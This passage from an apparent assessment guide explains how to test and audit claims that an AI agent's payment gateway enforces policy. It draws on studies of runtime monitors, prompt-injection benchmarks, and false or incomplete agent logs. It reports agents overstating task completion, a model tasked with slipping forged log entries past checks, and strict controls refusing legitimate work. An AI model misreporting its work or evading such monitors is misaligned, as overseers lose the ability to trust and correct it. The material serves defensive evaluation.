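A refused request can still have an effect. When Cui and colleagues tried a rival monitor called ActPlane, it denied a request to create a forbidden file but left an empty file behind. A tester who looked only at the error message would have recorded a pass. Cui's team tested their own monitor, ContractWarden, mainly by checking what each system call returned and what had changed afterwards, rather than relying on the audit log alone. For the treasury, the payment service's statement shows what changed. The testers should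 save it before each attempt, wait as long as the service can take to process a transfer, and then compare it with a new statement.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested APC, a control outside the model that checks each tool call against the agent's permissions and its earlier actions. One group of attacks tried to remove a user from a Slack workspace. They all failed whether APC was on or off, so their failure is not evidence that APC works. A transfer of 12,000 USDC from an account that holds 5,000 would be an equally useless test. Each forbidden payment should copy a payment that has just succeeded, with one detail changed.

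| Test | Treasury version | Result the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Send 10 USDC to a listed recipient with a valid grant | One transfer on the statement |
| Forbidden action | Change the recipient to an unlisted one; separately, exceed the limit per transfer and the daily total | No transfer |
| Changed parameters | Present a grant for one listed recipient with the address of another | No transfer |
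| Stale approval | Present a grant after it expires, or after the recipient leaves the list | No transfer |
| Repeated use | Present one grant twice in a row, then many times at once | Exactly one transfer each time |
| Alternative path | Try every route in the inventory, with the access that the threat model gives an attacker | No transfer outside the policy |
| Unavailable check | Switch off the gateway, the policy system and the decision log in turn | No transfer until the component returns |
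| Faulty start | Restart the gateway with a missing or damaged policy file | No transfer |

The unlisted recipient can be another account that the company owns, so the money stays in the company if the gateway fails.

In Muruaga's tests, APC rejected approvals that had expired, had already been used, came from another session or were presented with different parameters. It also refused to act when it couldn't reach its record store. The treasury gateway should likewise refuse transfers when it can't reach its decision log, because a transfer with no log entry would leave the claim undecided.

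One of Muruaga's attacks did succeed. APC keeps a record of earlier actions only within a session, so it can't connect a document read in one session with a message sent in the next. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation. The treasury testers should split a series of payments that together exceed the daily limit across two agent sessions, in case the gateway's daily total resets with each session.

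The alternative paths deserve the most testing, since all of SpecHarness's failures came from indirect routes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway on a separate machine, notes that the gateway alone can't stop a compromised agent from using built-in tools instead. Whether the agent can do so depends on the deployment, so the company has to test the server the agent actually uses.

Outages can be partial too. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a control with four tiers: fixed rules, automatic classifiers, a second language model and a person. By default, the second model evaluates at most 100 actions a day, after which the system relies on the first two tiers. A short test would never reach that state. If a check has a usage limit, the test plan should use it up and then repeat the forbidden actions.

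### Take the model out of the test

Fokou first sent attacks through three language models, but all three refused to propose any of the harmful actions, whether the control was on or off, so those tests couldn't measure the control. Fokou then sent harmful tool calls directly to the control, as a fully compromised agent might. The treasury claim's threat model assumes the agent may attempt anything its tools and files allow, so testers of that claim should also write the requests themselves.

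Muruaga used a similar method, inserting the attack after the agent's first legitimate tool call. Muruaga notes that this doesn't represent an attacker who mixes harmful and legitimate calls over many turns or learns from each refusal. At least one treasury tester should therefore see every refusal and be free to change the next attempt. Tests of permitted payments still need to use the real agent, because a gateway that accepts the testers' neatly written requests may reject the agent's versions.

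### Report results by class

Muruaga's best-known test set, InjecAgent, contains 1,054 attack cases. In 544 of them the attacker tries to steal data, and in the other 510 to cause direct harm. APC can forbid combinations of actions within a session, such as reading private data and then sending something outside. It blocked every data-stealing case. But 60.4 per cent of the direct-harm cases succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent was already allowed to take. The pooled success rate is:

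(0 × 544 + 0.604 × 510) / 1,054 ≈ 308 / 1,054 ≈ 29.2%

Neither class had a success rate near 29 per cent. The pooled figure overstates the rate for data stealing and halves the rate for direct harm. It also depends on the mix of cases. With no change to APC, it would be 6 per cent if direct harm made up a tenth of the set and 54 per cent if it made up nine tenths.

The treasury company should look at the higher figure. Sending money to a stranger takes one call to a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a rule about combinations wouldn't stop it. Muruaga leaves checking individual parameters to other controls, and for treasury-01 the gateway is responsible for that.

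Neither rate predicts how often an attack on a working agent would succeed. InjecAgent fills in the agent's scratchpad, its record of the steps taken so far, before the test begins. Muruaga then checked whether APC would block the attacker's tool after those steps, so the 0 per cent means that APC's rules covered all 544 prepared cases. That result also depends on the configuration. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions from it, 39.9 per cent of the data-stealing attacks succeeded.

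Pooling also hid a weakness in the live tests. Across 609 combinations of a task and an attack, 18 attacks succeeded, or 3 per cent overall. Twelve of the 18 created calendar events in an office workspace, a type of attack that succeeded 30 per cent of the time.

The results for each class also need to include the number of cases tested. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 100 per cent for one agent in one risk category, but warns that the figure is based on three cases.

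### What zero failures prove

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 security properties. Some tests checked that a restriction follows data from one process to another, and others checked that the monitor cuts off connections already open. Another test broke the setup in six ways and confirmed that the supervised task never started. The researchers ran each test 30 times, and all 570 runs passed.

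Suppose the runs were independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure. The probability of no failures in 570 runs would be (1 − p)^570. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/570) ≈ 0.0052

On that assumption, the failure rate is probably below about 0.5 per cent. The same formula gives the 59 clean approvals that Taneja and Weber require for a 5 per cent bound.

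The assumption doesn't fit these tests. Repeating one case 30 times can reveal a timing error or something left over from an earlier run, so Cui and colleagues had good reason to run the repeats in random order. But ContractWarden applies fixed rules, so a case that passes once will usually pass again, and the repeats provide almost no information about untested cases. If each of the 19 cases counts as one trial, the upper bound rises to 14.6 per cent. Even that bound is generous, because it is valid only if the cases are a random sample of possible attacks, and Cui and colleagues chose them to match their own threat model.

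Software can make such results look more certain than they are by understating the uncertainty about other cases. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, notes that the calculated confidence interval can shrink to a single point when related groups of tests all give the same result.

The failure rate in a random sample is a poor guide to the failure rate in an attack, because an attacker can adapt. ContractWarden can protect files created later inside a listed directory, but only to a depth of 31 levels. One of the 19 tests confirms that protection stops at the next level, and it counts as a pass because the design specifies that limit. A random sample of ordinary files would hardly ever include one that deep, but an attacker who has read the documentation could choose that depth every time.

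*Cortex* counts a multi-pass adaptive attack as one trial with its own fixed budget. By that standard, a treasury tester who makes 50 attempts, learning from each refusal, has completed one trial. The test report should state how much time the tester had and what information the company provided.

Testing can also miss rare flaws. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, below a certain rate of harm, a clean result from any evaluation within a given size limit is uninformative. Suppose one in every 10,000 random requests gets past a gateway. A test of 570 independent requests would miss the flaw 94 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the company would need about 30,000 requests.

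A "0 per cent" reported without a denominator or rounding rule is weaker still. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines safety results published by AI developers, notes that such a figure doesn't even establish that there were no failures. More elaborate statistics can't fully make up for weak sampling. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical bounds for agents that work through several steps, warns that its certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

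The most useful summary of the ContractWarden result is therefore that 19 of 19 chosen properties held in 30 runs each, on one Linux version. The company should list the treasury cases in the same way and leave out the 0.5 per cent. One failure within the threat model would still contradict the claim.

### The cost of strict refusals

A gateway that refuses everything fails only the tests that require a transfer to go through. Fokou's results show how much usefulness a gateway can lose by refusing too many requests, even if it doesn't refuse them all.

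| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The settings differ in how they use a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text. Under maximum security, the classifier examines every action that reaches it. Under the default setting, seven types of action, including emails, web requests and file deletions, skip it and go to the second language model. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrongful refusals by misclassifying ordinary emails and file contents as attacks. The other four came from the second model, and Fokou warns that they might not recur in another run.

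The three attacks that got through by default were a deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible address and a command that lists a program's settings. The second model classified each of them as harmless. It receives only the proposed action, so that planted text elsewhere can't influence it, but this also means it doesn't receive the user's request.

A refusal rate of 36 per cent would stop about four of the treasury company's 12 invoices. Someone would have to pay them another way, and a finance team that does this every day will soon want a permanent way around the gateway. The default setting looks much better, with no refusals in 50 actions, but that is a small sample. Even if it were a random sample of normal work, the true refusal rate could be almost 6 per cent.

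Both block rates are probably higher than the system would achieve on new cases. Early tests exposed gaps, such as unprotected credential files, and Fokou added rules to close them before measuring the reported results. That is the right way to improve a control, but it means the 280 cases were no longer an independent test.

In Muruaga's simulated banking tasks under attack, APC's strict setting reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent. The share rose to 58.8 per cent when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions. The company should therefore run a normal week's payments through the gateway, count the wrongful refusals and publish that number beside the number of blocked attacks.

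Better information can sometimes reduce refusals of safe tasks without letting more attacks through. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes allowing an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission for that action. In simulated cases, a version with information only about who might have written each piece of information refused 35 of 208 safe tasks. With authenticated records of who had written it, the system refused none. Both versions blocked all 48 unsafe cases.

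### Results limited to what the test exercised

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran agents on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks that contain planted instructions. The agents only read data in these runs, so they say the results are no evidence of how the defence handles actions with effects. If an agent never tries to change anything, there will be no violations to record, whatever the defence does.

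The treasury company could make this mistake by relying on a month of clean logs. If the agent spent the month reading statements and drafting payment requests that nobody submitted, the gateway received no requests to refuse. The test report should therefore give the number of forbidden requests that reached the gateway. For the alternative paths, it should record how far each attempt got, since an attempt that fails because of a mistyped address doesn't test the block.

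Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest a way to check whether a test could have failed. They weaken one rule at a time in a formal model of the defence and see whether the security check reports a violation. If it doesn't, the check would have passed with or without that rule. The company can do something similar on a separate copy of the gateway connected to a simulated account. It switches off the recipient rule and reruns the test plan, and the test with an unlisted recipient should now produce a transfer. If every test still passes, the plan isn't testing that rule.

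### What a proof leaves to be tested

Tests cover only the cases that someone tries. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that two defences may behave identically in every interaction tested and differ in the next one, so a finite series of tests from outside can't distinguish them. A proof can cover every case if its assumptions hold.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove such a result for agents that look for security holes in a client's websites. In their example, the agent may contact only subdomains of example.com, may use only two kinds of web request that retrieve information, and has a total budget of 10,000 requests. It may send its findings only to the operator's dashboard. A monitor admits an action if its target is in scope, its type is allowed and not separately forbidden, the budget is sufficient, and any declared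 disclosure goes to an approved place. For a limited resource r, the budget condition is:

costᵣ(e) + Σⱼ costᵣ(eⱼ) ≤ B(r)

Here e is the proposed action, the eⱼ are the actions already admitted, and B(r) is the budget. The theorem is that for every finite sequence P of proposed actions:

Run_C(P) ⊨ C

Run_C(P) is the sequence of actions that the monitor admits, and ⊨ C means that this sequence satisfies the contract C. The proof goes one action at a time. An empty sequence satisfies the contract. If the monitor refuses an action, the sequence doesn't change, and if it admits one, that action has passed every check, so the sequence still satisfies the contract after each step. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the argument.

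The theorem covers sequences that no tester would think of, and it assumes nothing about the language model's behaviour. But like the search for paths, it depends on event-mapping completeness and mediation coverage. David and colleagues leave each deployment to ensure both, and to ensure that the monitor's code is correct and that every disclosure the contract is meant to control is extracted.

In their example, a page on example.com redirects the agent to an out-of-scope domain. The monitor refuses the redirected request if it receives it. But if the agent's web software follows redirects without going through the monitor, the request goes out unchecked, so a deployment can fall short even though the theorem remains true.

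Muruaga's work includes a sound proof whose assumption failed in practice. A theorem about APC rules out prohibited outcomes if its list of forbidden combinations is complete. Only the live tests revealed that the list was incomplete, when four attacks deleted files because nobody had put reading followed by deleting on it.

The treasury company could have someone prove that the gateway's rules never permit more than 30,000 USDC in 24 hours. It would then need tests for what the proof takes for granted:

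| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| Every transfer reaches the gateway | Try the alternative paths, and look for transfers on the statement that the gateway didn't log |
| The gateway identifies every transfer correctly | Submit batch files, allowances and redirected requests, and compare the gateway's record with the statement |
| The running code follows the proven rules | Send the same requests to the gateway and to a separately written program that applies the rules, and investigate every difference |
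| Nothing relevant changes between the check and the transfer | Change the balance and the approved list while transfers are in progress |
| The rules cover every outcome the company wants to prevent | Ask people outside the project to describe bad payments, and see whether the rules refuse them |

Once the company has proved that the arithmetic of the daily limit is correct, testing thousands of random amounts would add little. The testers can concentrate on the connections between the gateway, the payment service and everything else that holds a credential. The last assumption will always depend partly on judgement, because neither a proof nor a test can show that people have thought of every bad outcome.

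### Who ran the tests

Muruaga, Fokou, and Cui and colleagues each tested their own system. A search in October 2026 found no independent evaluations of these enforcement systems, although some may exist.

The nearest substitutes are comparisons by rivals. Cui and colleagues ran ActPlane once on each of their 19 properties, and it fully passed nine. They caution that the properties suit ContractWarden better because they were derived from its threat model, and that several of the other ten results reflect different design goals. Muruaga compared APC with a control called Progent on the same tasks. Neither let any attack through, and the agents completed about as much work with either. Both comparisons are informative, but in each a competitor chose the test and configured the other system.

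The assessor of the treasury claim therefore can't substitute published results for new tests. The company should freeze the gateway release and its configuration, run its own test plan and hand over the results, including the failures it repaired. The assessor should then write more cases for each row of the plan, without showing them to the company first, and run them on the system that will hold the money in November.

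## Keep records that can settle the claim

When the assessor judges the treasury claim in December, the verdict will depend on which records from November survive and who wrote them. Tests can't replace those records, because they can show how the gateway responds when somebody tries to misuse it but not what happened that month.

### Three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action in its scope met a stated policy:

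- *Contradicted*: the required records establish that an action within the scope took place and violated the policy.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action within the scope, and each of those actions complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither of the above applies, and the assessor names the missing record.

Compliant actions alone are not enough to support such a claim, however many there are, and one well-documented exception is enough to contradict it. Suppose the gateway's log lists 200 transfers in November, all within the policy. If a 201st transfer had sent 12,000 USDC to a stranger without going through the gateway, the claim would be false, but the log would look exactly the same. The assessor therefore also needs evidence that no transfer bypassed the gateway.

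In some violations, something is missing, such as an approval that nobody gave. The approval's absence from a log proves the violation only if the log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have approved the action.

### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply the verdicts to a teaching case whose records they constructed without running an agent. A firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise its contents and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The narrower, auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Before such an email goes out, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant that lists the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. One grant may cover several documents for the same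 recipient.

The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each write their own log. The authorisation server issues the grants and records who approved each one. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which records deliveries and computes each attachment's fingerprint itself.

In state A, the assessor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent was able to do but contains no record of any email, so the assessor cannot settle the claim about March.

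State B adds the logs for email tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant, and the authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, with a matching fingerprint. This email complied with P-7, but the claim remains undecidable until the assessor has matched every other delivery in March.

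State C concerns tx-23, which the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window but no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's complete log for the relevant period contains no grant that covers it. Those two records contradict the claim, even if records of other emails are missing.

In state D, the agent's log lists no grant for an email called tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong, and the verdict on this email is undecidable. The assessor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

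In state E, the agent's log is signed and passes every integrity check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant for the fourth email, but nobody can tell whether the claim covers it without knowing whether the agent sent it. Recording which program sent each message at the gateway could settle the question in future.

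The treasury claim avoids this last problem because it covers every transfer, whoever starts it.

### Why an agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that an assessor who has only the agent's log can never return "supported". Their model treats the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party, and assumes that:

- The audited party may leave an action out of its records but never invents one.
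- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records.
- When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves. Let R(w) be the records the assessor reads in world w, and let V be the rule that turns records into a verdict. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

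Now take two worlds, w and w′, that leave the same records, and suppose the claim is true in w but false in w′. The rule has nothing else to go on, so it must return the same verdict in both:

R(w) = R(w′) ⇒ V(R(w)) = V(R(w′))

"Supported" would be wrong in w′, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

The coverage result follows from this. Suppose that in any world, the agent could have sent one more email without a grant and left the independent records unchanged. This is true whenever the assessor has no independent records. If the claim is already false in w, a sound rule can't return "supported". If the claim is true in w, let w′ be the same history with the extra email. The independent records are the same by assumption, and the agent leaves the email out of its own log, so R(w) = R(w′). But the claim is false in w′, so the verdict must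 be "undecidable", however many compliant emails the log contains.

With a mail gateway, the argument no longer holds, because the gateway's log would record the extra email. This works only if every email has to pass through the gateway. If the agent can send mail another way, the two worlds again leave the same records. An independent record is therefore necessary to support the claim, but not sufficient. Relying on it requires the same search for other mail paths as relying on the gateway to block emails.

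For the same reason, the independent records must show approval of the action's arguments, such as the recipient, and they must be complete. If only the agent records approvals, or the server's log omits the recipient, the records could be the same whether or not anyone approved this particular email. An assessor has to check completeness separately from integrity, because a signature shows that nobody has altered the entries in a log but can't reveal an action that the agent never logged.

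The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is the least realistic part of the model. This assumption matters most for contradictions. In state C, the agent's own entry helps establish that the agent, rather than an employee, sent tx-23, but that evidence is weaker if agents can invent entries. Dropping the assumption doesn't make the agent's log better at supporting a claim, because it only adds histories that the assessor can't tell apart.

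### Draft rules for approvals and audit logs

The verdict in state C depends on treating a click in a chat window differently from a grant. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, makes the same distinction. It states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It requires the confirmation to be tied to a verifiable grant from the authorisation server, for example by sending the user a request on a separate device. The draft adds that its suggested protocol for this fits poorly with approvals in the middle of a task, and that more design work may be needed.

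An IETF working group adopted the July draft by Kasselman and colleagues, then replaced it in September 2026 with a draft called AIMS. Zhao and colleagues quote AIMS for the same sentence about confirmations. AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

The July draft also requires companies to keep durable, tamper-evident audit logs of authorisation decisions, and enough information to reconstruct what the agent did and under what authority. According to Zhao and colleagues, AIMS lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. These include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log with only these fields might record that somebody authorised an email but not who it was addressed to. That would not settle the claim about March, so the firm must also log the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

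*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact request that the agent's system sends after authorisation. This would provide the missing evidence for requests that go through the signing component, but it can't reveal requests that bypass it. Munoz works for a vendor, Keel API, and the proposal is an individual submission that no working group has adopted.

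Under another individual draft on the IETF's site, each participant in an agent's work writes its own audit records, and independent third-party logging is optional. The third-party logs may matter most for a claim about an agent, unless one of the other participants is already independent of the agent and its team.

### A tamper-evident log can still be false

In a hash chain, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much this protects a reader when the log is wrong from the start. They modified the harness of aider, a coding agent, to write a false log while it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness's own hash chain flagged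 none of the 28 false logs. A separate log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28.

The chain worked as designed, since nobody changed the entries after the harness wrote them. The experiment shows that a harness can invent entries, contrary to the assumption in Zhao and colleagues' model. It used only one harness, which the researchers had modified, so it doesn't show how often harnesses invent entries.

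Dai and colleagues found more worrying evidence in unmodified software. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, its logs had this or a similar gap in 19 of 28 runs. Of the 365 unaltered records they compared with the outside log, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

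They also used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A model from another company also found none, but no human checked a sample of these particular verdicts.

The outside log in their experiments records messages between the harness and the model, as well as the programs started and files changed on the computer. One check looks for events in this log that are missing from the harness's record, and the other looks for entries in the harness's record that have no counterpart in the log. In 84 runs for which the researchers fixed the rules in advance, the two checks together found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for additions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

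In an earlier test, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions chosen in advance, they also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had one cause, which the researchers removed by extending an exception to more log formats. A company that installs such a system should expect to adjust it to its own software before the alarms are useful, and then test the adjusted rules on new records.

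A harness can also give the model false information. In one experiment, a program changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log. The messages in the outside log then contained the same false result. But the outside log also held the exit code that the test program had returned to the operating system, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the treasury company, the payment service's statement serves the same purpose as the exit code, because it comes from the system where the effect occurs.

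All these results assume that the harness can't write to the outside log or contact the model by another route. Dai and colleagues enforced both restrictions in the 84 runs. They tested five harnesses on short coding tasks, so their detection rates don't carry over directly to payments.

### Careful readers and confident agents

An assessor without an independent record might try to spot a false log by reading it closely. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving three language models and a panel of people 115 original records and 115 altered copies, after screening out obvious alterations.

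| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also suspected two in five of the genuine records. The same models correctly identified the software fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. The records are therefore useful for finding out what went wrong when nobody has reason to doubt them, but much less useful in a dispute about whether they are true.

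The agent's own account of its work is even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues tested seven models on 87 tasks and found that the rate of claimed completion exceeded the pass rate on the tasks' official tests by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points, depending on the model. So even with the smallest gap, the agent claimed completion but failed the tests in at least 28.7 per cent of attempts.

The agents weren't necessarily lying, since an agent may misread a requirement or fail to notice that its last step didn't work. Their claims were also about finishing tasks, not obeying a security policy. The treasury company should still treat a message such as "invoice paid, within policy" as a reason to check the account statement, and give it no weight in the verdict.

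### Match the treasury records

To apply the treasury claim's decision rule, the assessor should compare the payment service's statement with the gateway's log in both directions.

| Statement | Gateway's log | Possible explanation | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transfer | A matching permit | An ordinary payment | None, if the policy in force allowed that amount and recipient |
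| A transfer | No permit | A route around the gateway, or a lost log entry | Contradicted if the transfer broke the policy or an attacker within the threat model could use the route; otherwise undecided |
| A transfer | A permit for another amount or recipient | Something changed the request after the check | The same as for a transfer with no permit |
| No transfer | A permit that the gateway marked as used | The payment failed or is late | No violation, but the assessor checks the next statement |
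| Missing for one day | Any | The company lost the statement or never obtained it | Undecided, unless other evidence contradicts the claim |

Each permit should match only one transfer. Otherwise, an assessor might accept two payments of 9,000 USDC based on one permit. Dai and colleagues found a similar flaw in their own checking rules when they gave the rules to a language model and asked it to get false entries past them. All 35 entries that reused a genuine sentence passed, because the check tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. After the researchers changed the rule so that each event could account for only one entry, the model failed in all 50 new attempts.

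The security team could also send the assessor a fingerprint of the latest log entry every evening. If someone rewrote the log in December, the old fingerprints would no longer match. The comparison with the statement is still needed to test whether the log is complete.

The treasury claim would also be false if there were a usable route that nobody used, and matching can't reveal one. Zhao and colleagues' argument applies here too, so no sound rule could support this part of the claim from transfers alone. The company can narrow the gap by asking the payment service for the whole month's history of keys, sessions and allowances. Lists from the first and last days would miss a key created on the 10th and revoked on the 12th. Even a full history won't show every weakness, such as a way to sign as somebody else. For unused routes, a result of "supported" from the treasury rule means only that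 the agreed search found none, which is less than Zhao and colleagues' definition demands.

### The privacy cost of a second record

A second record creates another copy of information that someone could steal or misuse. The outside log in Dai and colleagues' experiments contained everything that passed between the harness and the model. It had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and the version they stored was 2.78 times the size. For the treasury agent, such a log would include every invoice the agent read, with suppliers' names and bank details, and possibly passwords from configuration files.

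The treasury claim doesn't need any of that. The statement already exists, and the gateway needs to log little more than the amount, recipient, time, grant and policy version. A record of effects is usually much smaller than a record of everything the agent read and wrote, which is another reason to define the action class by its effect.

Zhao and colleagues don't analyse privacy in detail, but they recommend that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, and that the company limit access to the record and how long it keeps it. In the email case, the gateway can store an attachment's fingerprint instead of the file. Kasselman and colleagues similarly advise services to log the identifier or fingerprint of an access token (the credential that carries a grant), because an attacker who found a complete token in a log might be able to use it.

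A fingerprint still reveals something, since anyone who has the same file can check whether the agent sent it. It can show that the agent sent the approved document, but not whether that document named a client. To claim that its agent never discloses clients' names, the firm needs access to the contents and an assessor to interpret them. The firm should therefore write the claim before it decides what to log, and keep the records until the assessor has reached a verdict and the time for disputing it has passed.

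### What the approver understood

Even complete records can't show what was in an approver's mind. In the email case, the authorisation server can show that a user's account approved a recipient and an attachment, but not whether the user opened the attachment or knew who the recipient was. Conversely, the confirmation for tx-23 didn't count as a grant, but the user may well have wanted the agent to send the email. The verdict that the email violated P-7 doesn't settle what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

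The records also depend on the assumption that only an account's holder uses it. That assumption was unsafe at the treasury company while IT could sign as two employees. Even with the new signing keys, an employee could lend a key to a colleague.

Approval times give some evidence of whether an approver was paying attention. If the finance director approves a list of 12 invoices four seconds after it appears, she almost certainly didn't read it. Taking ten minutes would prove little, since she might have been doing something else. The company could add harmless fake invoices to the lists and count how many its approvers catch. This would give an error rate for approvals in general, but the company wouldn't know whether she understood a particular invoice when she approved it.

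## What older certification schemes demand of a scoped claim

Assessors in other industries have judged scoped claims like the treasury company's for decades. Their schemes all require the claimant to define what the claim covers before anyone tests it. Depending on the scheme, the scope might be a product, a network, a safety function or a period of operation. No single scheme covers the whole treasury claim, but each has a rule that an assessor of agents can use.

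### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The table explains the main terms in Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022), using a hypothetical payment gateway. A newer edition of the standard's first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps these concepts.

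| Term | Meaning | For a payment gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | The hardware, software and guidance that evaluators examine | The program that checks transfers, but not the database of approved recipients |
| Security target | The document that sets out this product's boundary, threats, assumptions and requirements | A statement that the gateway refuses unlisted recipients even if the agent is hostile |
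| Protection profile | A reusable set of requirements for one type of product | Requirements that a group of banks publishes for all payment gateways |
| Assumptions | Conditions that the product's surroundings must meet | Only two named employees can edit the database |
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | How thoroughly evaluators check the claims, from 1 to 7 | Whether they read some of the code or none |
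| Evaluated configuration | The versions and settings to which the result applies | Release 4.2, with batch transfers switched off |

According to *Developer intro to CC* (2024), slides from the evaluation laboratory atsec, the developer and the evaluator use the security target to agree on the exact properties and scope. The target of evaluation can be a whole product or a small part of one, but nobody may present an evaluation of the part as an evaluation of the whole.

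The assumptions matter most to a buyer because evaluators accept them without testing them. A developer may make assumptions only about the target's surroundings, not its behavior, and evaluators can object to unrealistic ones. But the developer also chooses the target's boundary. In the example, the database is outside the boundary, so "only two employees can edit the list" becomes an assumption. If the database were inside, evaluators would have to check who can edit the list.

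A company that buys a certified gateway for its agent should therefore name, for each assumption, the person who makes it true in the company's own deployment, because an assumption with no owner is an untested part of the claim.

### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL4. Microsoft (2002) described the certificate as the result of a multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment and quoted a White House adviser who called it a great step forward for customers.

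The Windows 2000 security certificate was valid but narrow in scope. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US certification body NIAP, identifies the product as three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one particular hotfix. It assumes trustworthy and competent administrators, controlled access to the building, and a network where all machines are under the same management and follow the same security rules. NIAP calls this "a relatively benign environment" and gives no warranty.

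Evaluators judged Windows against NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which suits a non-hostile, well-managed group of users and protects against inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. NSA states that the profile is not intended for determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents. The profile lists no explicit threats because it derives its objectives from an organisation's policy. Any other system the computer communicates with must be under the same management, a condition that an office computer on the internet does not meet.

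In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, interpreted the profile to mean that customers should not connect the computer to the internet, use email on it or install software from any developer they couldn't trust completely. He concluded that the certificate gave reasonably strong confidence that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He pointed out that a program that very reliably paints the screen red could also earn EAL4 but would be useless to someone who needs a black screen. He acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix systems were no better.

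In the two official documents, NSA assumes that users cooperate, while NIAP expects that some may try to bypass the controls. A buyer who read both would have found it hard to tell whether the certificate covered a malicious employee.

"Conformant" also depended on interpretation. The profile listed two ways of selecting audit records, and Windows provided only one. NIAP ruled that one was enough, because the list was meant as "either/or" but the standard format could not express that. It also accepted that a requirement to test the underlying machine did not apply, since the hardware was inside the boundary. Both rulings are reasonable, and NIAP published them. The treasury company and its assessor will face similar questions, such as whether a failed transfer counts towards the daily limit, and should write down the answers before a verdict depends on them.

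The treasury agent reads invoices from strangers, so its environment is far from benign. A gateway's certificate could be valid yet provide no evidence about prompt injection if it assumed that everything connected to the gateway was cooperative. That would be a problem with the chosen assumptions rather than the certification method. A later operating-system profile under the Common Criteria lists network attackers and compromised applications as threats, although it still assumes that the user isn't hostile.

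### The boundary of a cryptographic module

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. The vendor draws a boundary around the module, and an accredited laboratory tests what is inside. The module may be a single chip or software library in a much larger product. It may also offer services that rely on unapproved algorithms, so the vendor must define an approved mode in which the cryptographic services use approved algorithms. The certificate doesn't cover the functions used in any other mode.

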